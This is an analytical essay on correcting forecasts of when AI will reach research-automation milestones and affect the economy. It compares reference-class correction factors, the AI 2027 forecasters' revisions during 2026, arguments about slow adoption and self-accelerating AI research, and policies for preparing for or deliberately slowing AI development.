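The GATE model calculates that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, close to a year's output of the United States. Actual investment was far lower. The model works out what an ideal planner would do, so this gap isn't a failed forecast. But the model's growth path depends on that investment, which is a reason to expect the growth to come later than in the model, if it comes at all.

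Auditors can already measure how late some of AI's effects have been. For example, AI-written code missed Amodei's date by about a year. But auditors can't yet test whether people underestimate AI's long-run effects. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, and even then a large effect might only be starting. On the tournament's question, a single year of 15% growth would prove that explosive growth was possible, but if no such year comes, nobody will know that until 2100.

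## What separate corrections do to AI timelines

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a median date of December 2030, four years away, for the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly AI that could replace a company's human researchers. The forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows the work down. The forecaster wants to correct it for past errors.

There is no record of settled forecasts about automated research, so the forecaster has to rely on the record of other kinds of forecasts. The factors here are illustrative and multiply the predicted wait. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities mostly expected progress too late, which suggests a factor of perhaps 0.7. The errors in forecasts about mathematics would justify a much smaller factor, but many forecasters have since allowed for the faster trend. Audits of general technology forecasts found no reliable bias in either direction, which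 suggests 1.0. Project overruns suggest up to about 1.5, which is high for a building project but slightly low for a student's thesis.

The forecaster also needs a range around the median of 4 years. If the natural logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, the wait has about a two-in-three chance of falling between half and twice the median. The 10th percentile is then 4 × e^(−1.28 × 0.7), or 1.6 years, and the 90th is 9.8 years.

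| Reference class | Factor | Corrected median | 10–90% range (years) | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI capability forecasts | 0.7 | Late 2029 | 1.1–6.9 | 32% | 3% |
| General technology audits | 1.0 | Late 2030 | 1.6–9.8 | 16% | 10% |
| Project overruns | 1.5 | Late 2032 | 2.4–14.7 | 6% | 23% |

The medians differ by about three years, while even the middle range spans eight years. The choice of class therefore makes little difference to someone who wants only a central date. It matters more to someone worried about an early arrival, because the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 is five times as high with the first factor as with the last.

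A forecaster who can't choose between the classes could give them equal weight. The three factors then nearly cancel out, leaving the median at about four years but widening the range to roughly 1.5 to 11 years. These figures assume the milestone eventually arrives. If there is a 10% chance that it never does, the probability of arrival by any given date falls by a tenth.

### From the milestone to its effects

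A correction to the milestone's date doesn't apply equally to its economic effects. Suppose the same forecaster expects half of large companies to hand most of their research to such AI two years after the milestone, in late 2032. Multiplying the whole six years by 0.7 would move this to early 2031, and multiplying it by 1.5 would move it to late 2035. But if capabilities arrive early and companies adopt them slowly, the forecaster should multiply the four years before the milestone by 0.7 and the two years after it by 1.5. The milestone then comes 1.2 years earlier than first forecast, but its effect comes after 5.8 years, close to the original date.

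The factor of 1.5 for adoption is even more of a guess than the others. It should be based on delays that auditors measured from when the capability existed, since otherwise it would count a late capability twice. The few cases so far, such as AI-written code, vary too much to estimate the factor from them.

Nobody can yet justify a correction factor for the eventual size of AI's effects. Calculating one would require past forecasts of final size for technologies whose effects have since levelled off. Even the errors in forecasts for fixed dates vary too much to help. Outcomes ranged from a tenth of the forecast for nuclear power to more than four times the forecast for solar power. Applying those two ratios to the 18% one-time gain in output that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed would give a corrected gain of anywhere from 2% to over 70%.

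### How the *AI 2027* forecasters revised their dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, during 2027. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In the four-year example, the most likely moment comes after about two and a half years, a year and a half before the median. An auditor who treated 2027 as the median would make the forecast look too early even if the distribution was right.

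In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to its forecast, and concluded that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the best score had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, and the scenario's forecast was 85%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The overall estimate depends on the averaging method, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

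At 65% of the scenario's pace, everything takes 1/0.65, or 1.54, times as long. That correction put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Task time horizons for new models had stayed on the fast trend, so both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also decided that Automated Coder would need a one-year horizon at 80% success, instead of three years. On a steady trend, cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of his year-and-a-half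 revision.

The August update changed the dates only slightly. The AI Futures Project now put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, but it had also dropped the mid-2025 test scores from the comparison, including the poor result on SWE-bench. Some of the apparent speed-up may come from leaving out those scores. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some of them had not assumed before.

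August also brought the method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, a gain of 1, and the speed-up at Automated Coder at 20, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months,

months to wait = 5 × log₂(19/1) = 21

which gives a date in the middle of 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after an adjustment, the wait is 15 months. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, the upper end of what a METR study measured, the wait is 33 months.

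Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the revenue method and the time-horizon method gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model understated the uncertainty. He lowered its chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His adjustment gives later dates more probability without relying on a factor from any reference class.

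The largest revision came in November, after METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario did not reach that level until five months later. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

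| Revision | Change in date | What the forecasters changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Superintelligence from 2027 to mid-2029, or mid-2030 after adjustment | Rate of progress |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier | Rate, and for Kokotajlo the required level |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Rate, methods and the assumption of no slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Rate of progress |

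None of these revisions changed the forecast of how large AI's effects would eventually be. The dates moved because the forecasters changed their minds about how fast AI was improving or how good it had to be.

Using the scenario's own record as a reference class would have given a different correction at each of three dates. The duration factor was 1.54 in February and, if progress was at 75% of the predicted pace, 1.33 in August. By November, AI's contribution to research had taken 19 months to reach a level that took 24 months in the scenario, which gives a factor of about 0.8. The November factor covers one measure at one company, while the other two average several measures, but the changes are still a reason not to rely on a factor from a single forecast that is still running.

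### The case for expecting delays

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread the way electricity and the internet did. On this view, after researchers invent a method, companies have to build useful products from it and people have to change how they work before the economy gains much. Each step takes time, and better models don't necessarily shorten the later ones.

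Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say its impact will be greater than that, so the two sides disagree much more about when the effects will come than about whether they will be large. Narayanan's view therefore supports forecasting a long delay between capability and effect, but gives no reason to reduce the forecast of the effect's eventual size.

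The argument is weaker for the research milestone. AI companies use their own models immediately and have strong reasons to reorganise around them, so the delays that slowed electricity's spread through factories would hardly apply. Narayanan separately objects that automating research tasks may not speed up science. He notes that individual researchers have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. If researchers everywhere use similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

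In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. A forecaster who corrects the two steps separately can find one, at least for dates, by expecting automated research in 2029 and most of its economic effects much later. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

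### The case that AI research is speeding itself up

Such a discontinuity would undermine the reference classes. An AI model may greatly speed up the work of building a better one, which a railway doesn't do for the next kilometre of track. If it does, we can learn little from old forecasting errors about how long the remaining work will take.

Cotra, who took no part in METR's Anthropic study, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each contributes half and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement with the same computing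 power takes nine times as much research labour. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times for today. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

If a tenfold speed-up keeps growing, forecasts that assume a steady pace will be much too late. Suppose the milestone in the four-year example needs eight years of progress at the old pace, and AI is now improving twice as fast. The table shows how the date depends on what happens to the pace next.

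| Pace from December 2026 | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 8 | Late 2034 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 4 | Late 2030 |
| Starts at twice and doubles every two years | 2.5 | Mid-2029 |
| Starts at twice and doubles every year | 1.9 | Late 2028 |

These dates are further apart than the medians from the three reference classes. They also make a factor of 0.7 risky. If recent forecasts were too late partly because AI had begun to speed up research, a forecaster who models this acceleration and then multiplies by 0.7 counts it twice.

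The evidence for the acceleration is narrow. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, which AI handles best. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central measurement is Anthropic's version of the benchmark index ECI. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

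Even if the doubling is real, it may not continue. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from judging how hard METR could look for one. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them are only now accepting what the companies had been saying for months.

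### The case for extending the trend

A forecaster who distrusts both arguments can extend a measured trend without a correction factor. This method did comparatively well in the audits, and it reflects delays or accelerations as soon as they appear in the data. But the forecaster still has to choose which part of the trend to extend. Greenblatt's doubling times for three periods, and the current one of 3.6 months, give quite different dates.

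Suppose automated coding needs a one-year horizon at 80% success, as Kokotajlo assumed in April. If the best models now have a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, their 80% horizon is probably about eight hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there would take about eight more doublings.

| Doubling time | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 4.6 | Mid-2031 |
| 185 days (2024) | 4.1 | Around the end of 2030 |
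| 135 days (2025) | 3.0 | Late 2029 |
| 3.6 months (current) | 2.4 | Spring 2029 |

The longest wait is almost twice the shortest, a ratio nearly as large as that between the factors 1.5 and 0.7. If the milestone needs a three-year horizon instead, the wait grows by another six to eleven months. So trend forecasters still use judgement to choose a growth rate and a required level, but others can check both.

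Cotra's January forecast now looks too low, which shows the risk of relying on the longer trend. A capability trend also doesn't show when companies will use the technology or how much it will change, so it can replace the first correction but not the one for adoption.

### Preparing for the wrong date or the wrong size

A late effect and a small one require different preparation, even though they look alike at first. Suppose a government expects AI to displace two million workers in 2031 and wants to save $20,000 for each, or $8 billion a year for five years. If the effect is half as large, it needs only $4 billion a year. If the effect is twice as large but comes five years later, it still needs $8 billion a year, but for ten years. In both cases, fewer people than expected lose their jobs in 2031. If the effect is late and larger, a government that decides in 2031 that the forecast was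 exaggerated and stops saving will have half the money it needs in 2036.

The best date to be ready also depends on the costs of being early and late. Suppose each year of preparing too early costs E and each year of preparing too late costs L. The total expected cost is lowest when the chance that the milestone has already arrived by the date of readiness is

E / (E + L)

If being late is as bad as being early, the government should aim to be ready by the median date, which is late 2030 in the uncorrected forecast. If being late is nine times as bad, it should aim for the 10th percentile, in the summer of 2028. Correction factors of 0.7 and 1.5 would move this second date to early 2028 and mid-2029. Knowing how bad it is to be late rather than early can therefore matter more than knowing the right correction factor.

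The size of AI's effects also changes this date. If the effects will be twice as large, and a late start then does twice as much harm, the government should be ready about four months sooner, even though the milestone's expected date is the same. If they will be half as large, it can take about six months longer. A correction for size would therefore help the government decide when to act, if anyone could calculate one.

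People also need to know which event they are preparing for. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when an AI system exists, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last could come before most companies have adopted the technology. Slow adoption would give a government more time to retrain workers, but might not give it more time to make AI safe.

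Some advocates have already changed their advice because of short timelines. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and argues that most non-technical people working on AI safety should switch to efforts that could slow development within 6 to 12 months. Under the four-year forecast, a project that needs three years still has a 66% chance of finishing before the milestone. The chance falls to 46% with a correction factor of 0.7 and rises to 84% with a factor of 1.5. Abandoning every long project would therefore be a mistake unless short projects are much more valuable, as Jurkovic believes they are.

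Individuals can also lose by preparing for the wrong future. Narayanan says that someone who expects AI to replace all human work may try to become rich quickly, while someone who expects it to make people more capable should spend the time learning skills. If the first person is wrong, they will have missed what he considers perhaps the best time in history to build those skills. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

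Governments and companies can also change the date itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The size of the delay depends on the policy. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule that companies must wait before using each new model for their own research. The delay is short in their model because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is almost as good. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies use to improve AI's capabilities, starting in January 2027, would cause a delay of about a year.

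Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. If such a policy delays the milestone, that delay shouldn't count as a timing error for forecasters who assumed no slowdown. An auditor should subtract the policy's estimated effect before measuring their error, and should leave it out of any factor used to correct later forecasts that make the same assumption.
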